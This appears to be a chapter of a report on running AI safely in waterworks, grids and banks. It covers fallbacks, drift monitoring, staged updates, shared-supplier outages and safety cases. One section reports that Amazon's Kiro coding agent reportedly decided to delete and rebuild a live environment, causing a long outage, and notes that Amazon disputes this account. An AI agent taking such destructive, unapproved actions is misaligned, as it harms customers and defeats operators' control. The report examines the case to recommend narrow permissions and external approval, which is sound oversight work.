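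Staffing has to match the worst hour. Suppose a water company has 50 such works and one person on duty to approve unusual doses, which is enough on most days. Then a storm floods 20 of the works, each needs an approval every ten minutes, and each approval takes three minutes. That is 60 minutes of work every ten minutes, so six people would have to work without a pause. The company needs either more people on call or a rule that puts some works on a fixed dose without waiting for approval.

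CI Fortify, CISA's programme on isolation and recovery, aims for much greater endurance: "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated", as quoted in POWER by JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense. Operators should assume that attackers already have some access to their OT, and should practise replacing damaged systems or switching to manual operation. If attackers have reached the local controller, the rule-based fallback may be unusable too.

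Few companies could easily staff this. Staffing one manual post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or 4.2 people working 40 hours each. One post at each of the 50 works would need 210 people. A company with 60 trained operators could cover 14 works, or 21 if everyone worked 60 hours a week, which is hard to sustain for months. The company therefore has to decide in advance which works to run by hand and which customers come first. CI Fortify similarly tells operators to identify priority customers and set service targets for them.

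Supplies can also run out. At the AI's usual dose, the invented works uses 24 kg of chlorine a day, so a stock of 1,008 kg lasts 42 days. At the fixed fallback dose of 2.5 mg/l, the same stock lasts only 34 days.

The plant also needs hand test kits, printed procedures, and radios that don't depend on the phone network. It should keep copies of its control software on site and check that they start without an internet connection, because CISA warns that restoring a system may require a licensing server outside the plant.

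A drill should test manual operation under realistic conditions. A two-hour exercise shows whether one shift can dose chemicals by hand, but not whether the night shift can take over from it or whether the test kits last. One weekend of manual operation a year would show both, and would mean running without the AI for 48 hours, about 0.5% of the year.

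## Updating and monitoring the AI in service

Operators who can take over by hand also need to know when to do so. An AI that passed all its tests can become unreliable as the river, the sensors and the surrounding software change. Engineers cause some of these changes when they install updates.

### What to record

CISA advises operators to list their AI components and anything that relies on them, and to log the AI's inputs and outputs. The AI should have its own identity in the logs, separate from any person or ordinary machine. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell whether the AI or an operator changed a setting.

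In the invented dosing example, the record of each dose should hold the time, the model version, the readings the AI received, the dose it proposed and the dose the pump delivered. The two doses differ whenever the guard or an operator steps in. At 2 kilobytes each, a year's 105,120 records take up only 210 megabytes, so there is little reason to discard any.

Operators need to note briefly why they override the AI, because an increase in overrides could mean that the AI is getting worse or that one shift distrusts it. A month without any overrides could mean that nobody is checking the AI's decisions. Increased use of the fallback can also be an early warning. If the rule-based controller used to run for two hours a month and now runs for 20, something has changed, even if the water has stayed within its limits.

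Test results come in after the water is dosed, so staff have to match each result to the right dose. For example, water tested at the first customer's tap at 14:00 received its dose at about 13:00. If the AI server's clock is ten minutes off, staff will match every test to the wrong dose.

Methods for updating and monitoring AI in service are still immature. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report that draws on three workshops and 87 papers, lists drift detection and logging across scattered systems among the unsolved problems. The report focuses on generative AI, but a waterworks has the same logging problem if its AI server, pump controller and historian each keep separate records.

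### Changed inputs and changed relations

Drift can affect the inputs or the relation between inputs and outcomes. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) defines *covariate shift* as a change in the inputs while that relation stays the same, and *concept drift* as a change in the relation while the inputs stay the same. A wet spring with more muddy days is a covariate shift, because equally muddy water still needs the same dose of chlorine. Concept drift occurs if a new farm upstream makes the water use up an extra 0.1 mg/l of chlorine without changing its muddiness or temperature.

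The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect changed inputs. If F(x) is the share of readings at or below x, the test finds the largest gap between the old and new shares:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

With *n* old readings and *m* new ones, a gap above about 1.36 × √((n + m)/(nm)) would occur by chance only 5% of the time. Suppose the works compares 90 daily muddiness readings from this spring with 900 from ten earlier springs, which gives a threshold of 0.15. If half of the earlier readings were below a certain muddiness but only 30% of this year's are, the gap is 0.20 and the test raises an alarm.

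However, the test assumes independent readings, and muddy days come in runs. If the 90 days contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, and the 900 only as much as 300, the threshold rises to 0.26 and the same gap is no longer evidence of a change.

In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) compared five drift-detection tests over 30 simulated days in which nothing had changed. The population stability index, which is popular in credit scoring, raised a false alarm on all 30 days when it had 50 records a day, but on an average of 1.6 days when it had 200. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test raised false alarms on an average of less than 0.5 days at every sample size. When the data did change, it detected the largest change on up to 90% of days. The study used one dataset and sampled it at random, so the simulated data had no seasons or runs of similar days. Singh also reports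 that a stricter threshold reduced false alarms, but the detailed results for all three tests that used it are the same with and without it.

The review *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025) points out that tests for changes in the inputs don't require data on outcomes, but the changes they find may not affect performance. An alarm is therefore a reason to test the AI on similar past days, and retraining may not be necessary.

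Detecting a changed relation requires outcomes. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart adds up small errors until chance is an unlikely explanation. After each hand test, let *e* be the residual the AI predicted minus the residual staff measured. The running total is

S = max(0, previous S + e − k)

and the works investigates when S exceeds a limit, *h*. The allowance *k* keeps ordinary scatter from building up.

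Suppose the errors normally average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.08 mg/l, and the works chooses k = 0.04 and h = 0.32. The farm then starts to affect the river. The next six weekly tests give errors of 0.12, 0.05, 0.15, 0.10, 0.08 and 0.14 mg/l. The total after each test is 0.08, 0.09, 0.20, 0.26, 0.30 and 0.40, so the alarm sounds in the sixth week.

Six tests is also the average delay in detecting a change of this size. If the errors follow a bell curve, false alarms occur about once in 340 weekly tests, or every six and a half years. A rule applied to each test separately, with the same false-alarm rate, would raise an alarm only for errors above 0.22 mg/l and would take 15 weeks on average to detect the change. Testing daily would cut the CUSUM chart's delay to six days, but false alarms would occur about every 11 months. A second total with the signs reversed would detect errors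 in the other direction.

Frequent checks also make false alarms accumulate. A monitor with a 1% chance of a false alarm each day has a 97% chance of at least one in a year. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) avoids this by simulating long runs in which nothing changes, then choosing a threshold that only 5% of those runs ever exceed.

The same paper splits a change in a classifier's score into a part due to a changed relation and a part due to a different mix of outcomes. The works could similarly separate the effect of a change in weather from other changes in its AI's error. Suppose the AI's average error is 0.05 mg/l on ordinary days and 0.20 mg/l in floods. If floods increase from 2% of the time to 10%, the overall average rises from 0.053 to 0.065 mg/l even though the AI is no worse in either condition. If the measured average is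 0.083 mg/l, the additional flooding explains 40% of the increase, and staff have to look for another cause of the rest.

### When outcomes arrive late

A hand test takes minutes, but a bank may not learn that a payment was fraudulent until the customer disputes it weeks later. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls this wait a blind period, during which an organisation has to rely on indirect evidence of unknown quality.

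The model's own confidence is one kind of indirect evidence. If a model assigns 95% confidence to each of 1,000 decisions, monitoring software can estimate that 950 are correct. When fraudsters change their methods, the model may get only 800 right while its confidence stays at 95%. According to the paper, such estimates are usually too high after a change like this, when the bank most needs them to be accurate.

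Retraining on late outcomes can also fail. In its experiments, *When Does Oversampling Help?* (2026) divides the delay in receiving outcomes by the time a new pattern takes to replace the old one. At a ratio of 0.25, outcomes arrive before the old pattern has been replaced, but at 2 the old pattern has gone by the time they arrive. If disputes take 60 days to arrive and a new type of fraud replaces the old one within 30, a bank that retrains on its latest disputes is training its model on a type of fraud that has already stopped.

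The bank can find out some outcomes early. Suppose its model blocks 2,000 payments a day, and staff phone 50 of those customers, chosen at random. If ten say the payment was genuine, then about 20% of the blocked payments were genuine, with a margin of error of 11 percentage points. The bank could never have got this figure by waiting, because customers don't dispute payments that never went through. Similarly, when an AI predicts an equipment failure and staff replace the part, they have to inspect the old part to find out whether it was about to fail.

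Until enough outcomes arrive, the operator can watch the inputs and overrides, and reduce the AI's authority if they look unusual.

### A controlled update

Engineers often respond to drift by retraining the model. CISA recommends refining models with new plant data, but someone has to check that data for sensor faults first.

Engineers should store the model, its training data, the code that prepares its inputs, and the guard's limits together under one version number. If they restore an old model but leave the new input code in place, they are running a combination that nobody has tested.

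The new version has to repeat all the old version's tests, including replays of past incidents. Engineers should compare the results case by case. A version that does better in 980 of 1,000 cases and worse in the other 20 will look good on average, but the works should reject it if those 20 are the floods. The old version's failure-free hours don't count towards the new version's record.

The next step is a limited release. Suppose a supplier with 200 sites tries the new version at five of them for 72 hours, a total of 360 site-hours. By the same formula as for failure-free tests, a fault that occurs at random once per 100 site-hours on average has a chance of 1 − e^(−360/100), or 97%, of appearing at least once. A fault that occurs once per 10,000 site-hours has only a 3.5% chance, but after the full release it would appear somewhere among the 200 sites every 50 hours on average.

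A 95% chance of seeing the rarer fault takes 30,000 site-hours, or 250 days at five sites. The supplier can get there faster by widening the release in stages:

| Stage | Total site-hours | Chance of having seen a fault that occurs once per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 sites for 72 hours | 360 | 3.5% |
| Then 20 sites for a week | 3,720 | 31% |
| Then 100 sites for a week | 20,520 | 87% |

Even if the fault appears only in the last stage, half the sites are still running the old version. But these figures don't apply to a fault that only a flood triggers, because it will stay hidden until a flood occurs at one of the trial sites. The supplier should therefore choose trial sites on different rivers and compare them with similar sites that have the same weather but still run the old version.

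Engineers should set the stop criteria before the trial, because they may be tempted to explain away bad results afterwards. Suppose the guard rejects one of the old version's doses per 1,000 site-hours. If the supplier stops the trial at the second rejection in 360 site-hours, it has a 5% chance of stopping a new version with the same rejection rate and an 87% chance of stopping one with ten times that rate. A single dose that puts the water outside its limits should end the trial immediately.

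Operators also need to rehearse and time going back to the old version, first on a test system and then at one site. They may find, for example, that the old version can't read the new database. If the supplier updated the AI because the river had changed, the old version may no longer be safe, and the site should switch to its fallback instead. CISA recommends contracts that leave operators in control of switching AI features on and off, and that require suppliers to warn them of signs that the AI can give bad advice.

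### Cloudflare's oversized file

A data update can do as much damage as a new model. Cloudflare carries traffic between websites and their visitors. Its Bot Management service uses a machine-learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a bot. The model needs a file listing its *features*, the traits of a request it uses to make the prediction. Cloudflare rebuilt this file from a database query every five minutes and sent it to every machine in its network.

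Cloudflare (2025) has published a detailed report on what went wrong on 18 November 2025. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the database's permissions as part of a security improvement. The query asked for the columns of a table without specifying which database they should come from. After the change it could see a second database, so it returned duplicates. The file normally had about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200. The new file exceeded the limit, and the software crashed because nobody had written code to handle that error. (Cloudflare says the file doubled in size, but doubling 60 gives only 120. The report doesn't explain the difference.)

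The first errors reached customers at 11:28. Visitors to websites on Cloudflare's newer traffic software saw error pages. The older software kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots would have turned away many real people. The wrong scores were harder to notice than the error pages because they came in the usual form.

Engineers had applied the database change to only some of the machines, so each new file was good or bad depending on which machine ran the query. The network recovered and failed again every few minutes, which looked like an attack. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, also happened to go down, which made an attack seem more likely.

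An automated test detected the problem at 11:31, but Cloudflare's staff didn't focus on the file until 13:37. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, and most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, after they sent out an old file that worked. Finding the cause took 129 minutes, and fixing it took another 53. The remaining services recovered by 17:06, after a backlog of login attempts had overloaded the customer dashboard. Cloudflare called the outage its worst since 2019.

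The model hadn't made a bad prediction, and accuracy tests wouldn't have found this fault. Cloudflare's planned remedies include checking its own files as strictly as it checks files from users, and adding more switches that can turn off a feature across the whole network. The published list doesn't include releasing the file in stages. Cloudflare says it has to send the file out quickly because bots change their tactics, but if a file crashes every machine running the newer software, releasing it to 1% of them first would expose the fault within seconds. Each file would need its own staged release, because the 11:30 file can be faulty even if the 11:25 file was good.

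### The AWS cost tool

The second outage involved an AI agent with permission to change infrastructure. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. The agent reportedly decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which left customers without the service for 13 hours. The newspaper also reported that AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the person using them, and that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval.

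Amazon disputes this account. It blames "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and says the same thing could have happened with any tool or by hand. It says Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had broader permissions than expected. According to Amazon, the interruption was brief and affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend, in one of its 39 regions, and no customer contacted the company about it. Amazon also rejects the newspaper's report of a second AWS outage involving AI.

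The two accounts agree that AI tools were involved and that permissions were too broad. Amazon calls the tools' involvement a coincidence and doesn't say in its statement whether Kiro deleted anything. Amazon is right that a person with the same permissions could have deleted the same system. Ordinary automation can fail too, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a much more disruptive 15-hour outage that October on a bug in automation software. But an agent chooses its own steps, so the person who starts it may not know that deletion is one of them. This is a reason to give an agent fewer permissions than its user.

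Amazon has since required peer review for access to live systems. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that the company didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access by agents.

A similar dispute followed in March 2026 over Amazon's retail website. The site had four serious incidents in a week, including one that kept shoppers from checking out for six hours, according to *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The Financial Times had seen an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor, and a later version without that reference. The newspaper also reported a new rule that junior and mid-level engineers needed a senior engineer's sign-off for AI-assisted changes, according to Fortune (2026) and The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*.

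Amazon says it introduced no such rule. According to the company, only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, none involved AI-written code, and AWS wasn't affected. In that incident, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon concedes that its systems let the mistake affect more than it should have. It is unclear from the public evidence whether the rule existed.

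Reviewing every AI-assisted change would take a lot of senior engineers' time. If a team makes 120 such changes a day and each review takes ten minutes, the reviews will take 20 hours a day, and tired reviewers will approve changes they have barely read. If only four of the changes could destroy something, reviewing those four would take 40 minutes. The works should therefore decide which changes need approval by the damage they could do, whether or not an AI helped to write them.

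### Controls that follow from the two outages

Four controls would have prevented or limited at least one of these outages. The last column applies them to the invented waterworks, which here also has an AI agent that maintains its servers.

| Control | Outage it addresses | At the invented works |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | AWS: the agent can't delete a live system | Agent can read logs and restart the AI server, but can't send commands to the pump controller |
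| Approval for irreversible actions | AWS: a second person sees the deletion first | Two people approve any deletion of historian data |
| Input validation | Cloudflare: machines reject the oversized file and keep the last good one | Pump controller rejects a sensor calibration file with duplicate entries |
| Staged release | Cloudflare: a few machines crash instead of the whole network | New calibration files go to one site first |

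The approval step should be part of the access system, outside the agent. Kiro's request for authorisation depends on how users configure it. If the agent's account has no right to delete, neither the agent nor a hurried engineer can skip the check. Permissions can also expire when the task ends, so that an agent given access for an hour's repair doesn't keep it afterwards.

Engineers can also make some irreversible actions reversible. Instead of deleting a database, the agent could disconnect it and leave it intact for 30 days. Engineers still have to measure how long restoration takes, because an environment that takes 13 hours to rebuild is of little use to a waterworks with six hours of treated water in its tank.

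Validation has to include a safe response to bad input. Cloudflare's older software kept running, but it substituted a score of zero, which made websites treat people as bots. At the invented works, a missing chlorine reading should trigger the fixed dose and never count as zero.

### Incident response

CISA advises operators to add AI failures to their existing safety and incident plans. At the hypothetical waterworks, the operator should first switch to a safe fallback and close the outlet valve if bad water is approaching, without waiting to learn the cause. Someone should then save the logs and the exact model version before anyone restarts or retrains the AI, since a restart may erase the evidence.

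Staff looking for the cause of a fault should check recent changes first. The first errors at Cloudflare appeared 23 minutes after the database change, but the team initially suspected an attack. A single list of every change to models, data, permissions and equipment would help staff check them quickly. They should still consider an attack, because an attacker could have made one of the changes.

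The AI should regain control only after engineers have reproduced the failure and shown that the corrected version handles it. If they can't reproduce it, the works could return the AI to an advisory role and monitor it under similar conditions. The law requires some incidents to be reported, so the plan should name the person who reports them.

The review after an incident has to go further than "user error". If an engineer had too many permissions, reviewers should ask who granted them, why nobody noticed, and how many other accounts have them. Amazon says its review process, Correction of Error, covers incidents whether or not they affect customers.

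Companies can also learn from each other's incidents, but Rao and colleagues list poor sharing of incident information as one obstacle to monitoring. On the day of its outage, Cloudflare published a report with a timeline and the faulty query. Other engineers can learn much more from that report than from the short statements about the AWS outage.

Staff can learn more from near misses than from failures because near misses happen more often. If the AI at the invented works gives one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, the guard will stop about nine a year, while the works aims for no more than one dangerous failure in 20 years. Staff can investigate each blocked command and add it to the replay tests that every later version has to pass.

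## Failures shared by many operators

A waterworks and a bank that rent their AI from the same company can lose it at the same time, even if each has tested it, protected it and trained staff to take over. Operators in trouble usually count on outside help. A grid imports power from neighbouring grids, and a hospital sends patients to other hospitals, but they can't do this if those grids and hospitals have failed too.

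Operators that use AI can have many suppliers in common. Thapa and colleagues define an AI system's supply chain as everything needed to build and run it, including training data, model weights, cloud companies, hardware and the channels that deliver updates.

### The London outage of October 2026

On 20 October 2026, one Google data centre in London lost power. Customers of the online bank Revolut couldn't pay by card or withdraw cash for several hours, according to ITPro's *The Google Cloud outage explained*. IBTimes UK's *What Took Halifax, Revolut Down?* (2026) reports that the video system for remote court hearings across England and Wales was down all morning, and that a family business in Preston couldn't download its vegetable orders.

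Google Cloud (2026) explains the cause. The building had two mains feeds, diesel generators, and batteries that lasted about five minutes. Staff had disconnected feed B for repairs when, at 06:53, an underground cable fault cut feed A. The generators should have started, but their two controllers measured the voltage on the far side of feed B's open switch, where the line was still live. Both registered a healthy supply, so neither started the generators. The second controller was a backup for the first, but it ran the same logic and used the same sensors.

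The servers lost power at 07:00, and the data halls had it back at 08:20, but most customers had to wait until 13:08 for service. Nearly four-fifths of their outage came after the power returned, because many storage devices had shut down abruptly and engineers needed to check them.

Google divides its London region into three zones so that customers can move to another if one fails. When one did fail, so many workloads moved at once that they overloaded the other two. If three zones share the load equally and one fails, each remaining zone has to carry 50% more. Zones running at 70% of capacity would then need 105%, so each has to stay below two-thirds full.

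Some of the spare copies were also in the wrong place. Apigee X, which manages connections between companies' software, keeps three copies of its data and needs at least two to run. It should have had one copy in each zone, but a scheduling error had put two in the zone that failed.

Google's list of services affected that morning includes speech recognition and a tool for building chatbots, so a customer could have lost its AI and its database at the same time, even though no AI had made a mistake.

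### Shared updates and data

An update can spread a fault to thousands of organisations long before the fault causes trouble. Microsoft's email and office services failed worldwide on 12 and 13 November 2026. WSOC-TV's *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reports that Microsoft traced this partly to a defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer. British police forces couldn't receive online crime reports, pharmacists warned of delayed prescriptions, and a European bond repurchase stopped, according to Financial Express' *Microsoft, AWS, Google Cloud* (2026).

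Business Today's *After ‘Black October’ comes ‘Blackout November’* also reports problems with the links from Anthropic's and OpenAI's products to Microsoft 365. An AI assistant can be running normally and still be useless if it can't reach the emails and documents it works on.

Shared data can make operators wrong together without any outage. Suppose ten grid operators forecast demand, and each typically misses by σ = 100 MW. If their errors have a correlation of ρ, the typical combined error for *n* operators is

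σ × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If the errors are independent (ρ = 0), many cancel out and the total error is about 316 MW. If all ten operators rely on one weather feed and make the same error (ρ = 1), the total is 1,000 MW. Each operator's forecast is equally accurate in both cases, so no operator can detect the difference by testing its own forecast. The difference appears when one operator runs short and asks the others for power, because with a shared error they are short too.

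### Similar reactions to the same signal

Systems from different suppliers can also cause trouble by responding in the same way. Suppose 200,000 homes have controllers that wait for cheap electricity, and the price falls at midnight. If each controller then starts a 2 kW appliance, demand jumps by 400 MW at once. If the controllers instead start the appliances at random times over two hours, demand rises by about 3 MW a minute.

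Trading software could behave similarly. In a hypothetical market, 20 funds each sell when the price has fallen by a set amount, and each sale lowers the price by another 0.4 percentage points. If their limits range from 5% to 24% in one-point steps, a 5% fall triggers one sale. The price is then down 5.4%, short of the next limit, and the selling stops. If all 20 funds use a model that sells at 5%, they all sell and the price falls 13% in total. The rule may be sensible for any one fund, and a test on past prices would probably not reveal the problem, because few funds were using the model then.

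### RAND's simulated grid

In the RAND working paper *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*, Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) tested how AI operators might interact on a power grid. In their game, some players generate electricity and others buy it for groups of consumers. Each player tries to improve its own result, and all are penalized when supply and demand don't match.

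At each step, the program picks one operator at random to change its output or consumption. The operator chooses option *a* with probability

Pr(a) = exp(T × u(a)) / Σ exp(T × u(a′))

where u(a) is its payoff if nobody else changes anything, and the sum covers all its options. Better options are more likely, especially if *T* is large, but an operator occasionally makes a bad choice.

Operators with AI could choose from their full range of options, while the others could only choose options close to their current setting. The researchers gave AI to 1, 3, 6, 10 or 12 operators of each type, and also to six operators of only one type. They ran each case 50 times for 1,000 steps.

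With three AI operators of each type, the grid as a whole reached a nearly ideal result and mostly stayed there. As that number rose, more runs fell to a much worse result. The paper doesn't give an exact turning point or the total number of operators, so nobody can convert the finding into a safe percentage for a real grid. It reports only that the grid did best when AI operators were in the minority.

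Suppose, with invented figures, that operators without AI can change their output by at most 10 MW at a time. One of them can then correct another's mistake in a single step. But if an AI operator makes a bad jump of 500 MW, the others need 50 steps to correct it, and another AI operator may make a second mistake before then. RAND's article for general readers says operators without AI struggled to respond to the others' unexpected moves. The paper describes them more positively, as a buffer that limits the damage.

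When the researchers restricted AI operators to small changes too, the slide stopped. But the grid then settled about 60 times as far from the ideal as it had with one or three AI operators of each type. This was still much better than the result after a slide.

The paper also tested three other advantages of AI: faster decisions, fewer lost connections, and a greater tendency to choose the best option. None caused a slide. The researchers tested each advantage separately, so the AI operators in the unstable runs had more options than the other operators but were no more likely to choose the best one. Real AI might well have both advantages, which could weaken the effect.

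The study has other limits. The researchers couldn't fully reproduce the earlier study they built on, the paper has had no formal peer review, and the simulated lines can't overload and start a chain of failures. A simulation like this can show that reasonable individual choices can add up to a bad result and identify which assumption causes it, but not how likely this is on a real grid. A grid company could learn more by testing several copies of its suppliers' actual controllers in a model of its own network. If the controllers disturb one another, the company could limit how far each may move in one step.

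### When the grid and the AI need each other

Very small electrical disturbances can stop a data centre for hours. In July 2026, the voltage at a site in the Netherlands dropped for three milliseconds and a utility breaker opened. The resulting cooling failure interrupted three cloud services for 14 hours and 55 minutes, according to Google Cloud (2026).

Data centres can also disturb the grid. Suppose ten of them, each using 150 MW, switch to their batteries during the same voltage dip. The grid suddenly has 1,500 MW more generation than it needs, and power stations may disconnect to protect their equipment.

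The worst case is a blackout that shuts down the AI the grid operator needs to restore power. Suppose the data centre's generators fail and engineers take eight hours to restore its supply. If the data centre then takes nearly five hours to recover, as the one in London did, the AI will be back nearly 13 hours after the blackout began. Any software the restoration plan depends on therefore has to run on site, on its own generator, for longer than the longest blackout the operator plans for. If the AI can't, staff need a plan that works without it.

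### What financial authorities have found

British regulators have directly overseen the services that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide to the financial sector since 13 July 2026, because a failure at one of them could affect many firms at once. But each firm still has to make its own contingency plans, according to the Bank of England's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties* (2026).

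IBTimes UK's *Banking Outages Put Big Tech in the Spotlight* (2026) reports that, according to the Treasury, over 65% of British organisations rely on these four companies. This figure includes all organisations that use them, even any that could keep working if one of the four failed. The EU has designated 19 critical suppliers under a similar law.

A European Central Bank paper published on 18 November 2026 found that relying on a few AI companies could amplify risks across the financial system, even when firms use the technology for different tasks, according to EconoTimes' *ECB finds shared AI providers pose risks to financial stability* (2026). One bank's credit scoring and another's fraud detection could therefore fail together if both depend on the same provider.

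Martin's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* (2026) reports that in August Andrew Bailey, who chairs the Financial Stability Board, an international watchdog, called on firms to prepare for "simultaneous disruption across multiple firms or shared technology dependencies". The board had warned in June that risks from AI agents can develop very quickly. TechCentral's *FSB urges banks to rein in AI agents* (2026) cites a survey in which 52% of financial respondents reported using agents. More than half of those users were only running pilots, so an outage now would probably do less harm than one in a few years.

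### Mapping suppliers' suppliers

An operator can't plan for a shared failure without knowing which dependencies it shares with others. Suppose the invented waterworks now rents its dosing AI as a cloud service. An engineer lists everything the service needs, asks each supplier what it depends on, and follows each chain until it reaches something the plant can do without or has its own tested backup for.

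| What the works needs | Supplier | Supplier's supplier | If it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dosing model | AI company | Cloud X | Last dose expires after ten minutes |
| River and rain forecasts | Weather company | Cloud X | AI uses old forecasts |
| Staff logins | Security company | Cloud X | Staff can't sign in to change controllers |
| Data link | Phone company | Local substation | AI can't reach the pump |
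| Mains power | Electricity company | Local substation | Works runs on its generator |

The engineer then looks for names that appear more than once. Cloud X appears three times, although the works has no contract with it. The logins are the worst surprise, because an outage that stops the AI also prevents staff from logging in to choose another controller. The works needs a local login that doesn't use the internet.

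Dependencies between suppliers can be hard to see. In March 2026, power maintenance by a supplier cut off networking and control services at Nebius, which rents out computers for AI, according to Nebius' *Incident post-mortem analysis* (2026). When Cloudflare failed in November 2025, ChatGPT and other AI services went down at the same time, according to Jang's *Cloudflare outage temporarily disrupts global AI services* (2025). A company with two AI suppliers could have lost both if each relied on Cloudflare.

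Suppliers may not know all their own dependencies, so the engineer should also test the map. With the fallback running and staff standing by, the works could block all traffic to Cloud X for an hour and see what stops. An operator preparing to run in isolation, as CI Fortify asks, needs the same test. The engineer also has to keep the map up to date, because a supplier can move to another cloud without changing anything its customers see.

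### Comparing the backups

The works now has to choose a backup for the rented AI. The costs below are invented.

| Backup | Cost per year | Time to switch | What it may share with the main AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second AI supplier | $60,000 | 5 minutes if already connected, otherwise weeks | Cloud, network, sensors |
| Same model on a local server | $40,000 | 5 minutes | The model's errors, sensors |
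| Rule-based controller | $10,000 | Under a minute | Sensors |

Suppose the main AI is unavailable for 20 hours a year, and Cloud X causes five of them. If the second supplier also uses Cloud X, it covers only 15 hours, at $4,000 an hour. The local server covers all 20 at $2,000 an hour, but in a flood it will give the same wrong dose as the main AI. The rule-based controller costs $500 an hour, and the fixed dose can take over from it during floods. The non-AI fallback is therefore the best choice for this plant.

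A bank might choose differently. If simple rules let through $20,000 more fraud an hour than the AI would, 20 hours a year on those rules cost the bank $400,000. A second AI supplier that covers 15 of those hours would save up to $300,000 and cost $60,000.

A second supplier may also have too little capacity if its competitor's customers all switch to it at once, as happened in the neighbouring zones in London. The bank should pay for reserved capacity and regularly send the second supplier a small share of its live work, so that staff know the connection works. Neely (2026) reports in *Revolut and the Google Cloud outage* that Monzo, another British online bank, has gone much further and built a completely separate backup bank for such outages.

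### Average reliability and the worst day

A large supplier may still be more reliable than anything an operator could run itself. It can afford duplicate power feeds and engineers on duty all night, which a small water company can't. Operators' own systems fail too. NDTV Profit's *Six Days, Four Major Outages* reports that, in the same week as Microsoft's outage, a fault in the US aviation authority's telecommunications network stopped departures nationwide and a bug in JPMorgan Chase's own hardware slowed payments.

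These incidents don't show which kind of system fails more often, and neither does a tracker cited by Financial Express. The tracker counts 62 major outages at four large suppliers since January 2020, 18 of them in 2026 up to 10 November. The 2026 rate is nearly three times the average for the previous six years, but the suppliers have also grown, and the count doesn't measure how many hours a typical customer lost.

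Even if large suppliers are much more reliable on average, their worst day can be worse. Suppose 100 water companies each run their own AI, which is down for 20 hours a year at random times, for a total of 2,000 hours. If they all move to one supplier that is down for only five hours a year, the total falls to 500 hours, but all 100 companies lose their AI at the same time.

Now suppose none of the companies has a working fallback, and the region has five emergency crews, each able to keep one company's water safe. When the companies ran their own systems, more than five were almost never down at once, so the crews could cover nearly every outage. With the shared supplier, all 100 go down together and 95 get no crew. Unprotected supply in the region rises from almost none to 475 hours a year.

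No single company has a reason to reverse the move, because each has cut its own downtime by three-quarters. Spreading the companies evenly over four equally reliable suppliers would limit the worst outage to 25 companies. But four such outages a year would each leave 20 companies without a crew for five hours, so total unprotected time would fall only to 400 hours. If 90 of the 100 companies instead kept a working non-AI fallback, only ten would need a crew during an outage at the shared supplier, and the total would fall to 25 hours.

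## Writing and judging the safety case

The engineers at the invented waterworks now have test results, a guard, drill times, update rules and a map of their suppliers. None of these alone shows that the AI is safe enough to set the chlorine dose. A safety case combines them in one argument, which someone else can check before the AI takes control.

### The parts of a safety case

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety case as evidence and a clear, defensible argument for a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting. The *claim* is the statement the engineers want to prove. The *context* is where the claim applies, including the equipment, surroundings and software version. The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller ones until *evidence*, such as a test result, can support each of them directly.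 A good case also includes *stated doubts*, which are unproved assumptions and claims that still lack support.

Engineers often draw the safety case as a tree in Goal Structuring Notation, which has a different shape for each kind of part and a symbol for a claim that needs more work. The drawing makes it obvious when a branch is unfinished, which readers can easily miss in a 200-page report.

The wording of a claim needs as much care as the evidence for it. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, set a requirement that a simulated delivery vehicle "will not collide with the obstacle on any mission with probability of 0.1". Read literally, this allows a collision on 90% of missions. They presumably mean that at most 10% of missions may end in a collision, but a supplier and a customer could argue about such a sentence after an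 accident.

### A short case for the dosing example

The top claim for the invented works could be "While the river stays within the conditions on record, the water leaving the works falls outside 0.5 to 2.0 mg/l no more than once in 20 years." The context for this claim is one works, one version of the AI, a trained operator on duty, and a guard with its own muddiness sensor.

The argument depends on two numbers. The AI gives at most one unsafe command per 1,000 hours, so to meet the 20-year target, the guard may let through no more than about one in 175 of those commands. The other claims are about keeping those numbers true or limiting the harm if they are wrong.

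| Claim | Evidence | Stated doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Data: the records represent this river | Ten years of readings with 30 floods, checked against hand tests | No flood worse than those 30 |
| Model: at most one unsafe command per 1,000 hours | 3,000 hours of trials without one | Only about 60 of those hours were in flood |
| Guard: misses at most one unsafe command in 1,000 | Blocked all 3,000 unsafe commands that engineers sent it | All the sensors were working |
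| Operators: can close the valve within 50 minutes of the near probe's alarm | Twelve unannounced drills, the slowest taking 38 minutes | No drill during a real flood |
| Updates: no version takes control without its own evidence | Release records; a new 3,000-hour trial for each version | Staff may want to skip the 125-day wait if the river changes |

Small doubts add up, so an assessor who is 95% sure of each of the five claims may be only 75% sure that all of them hold.

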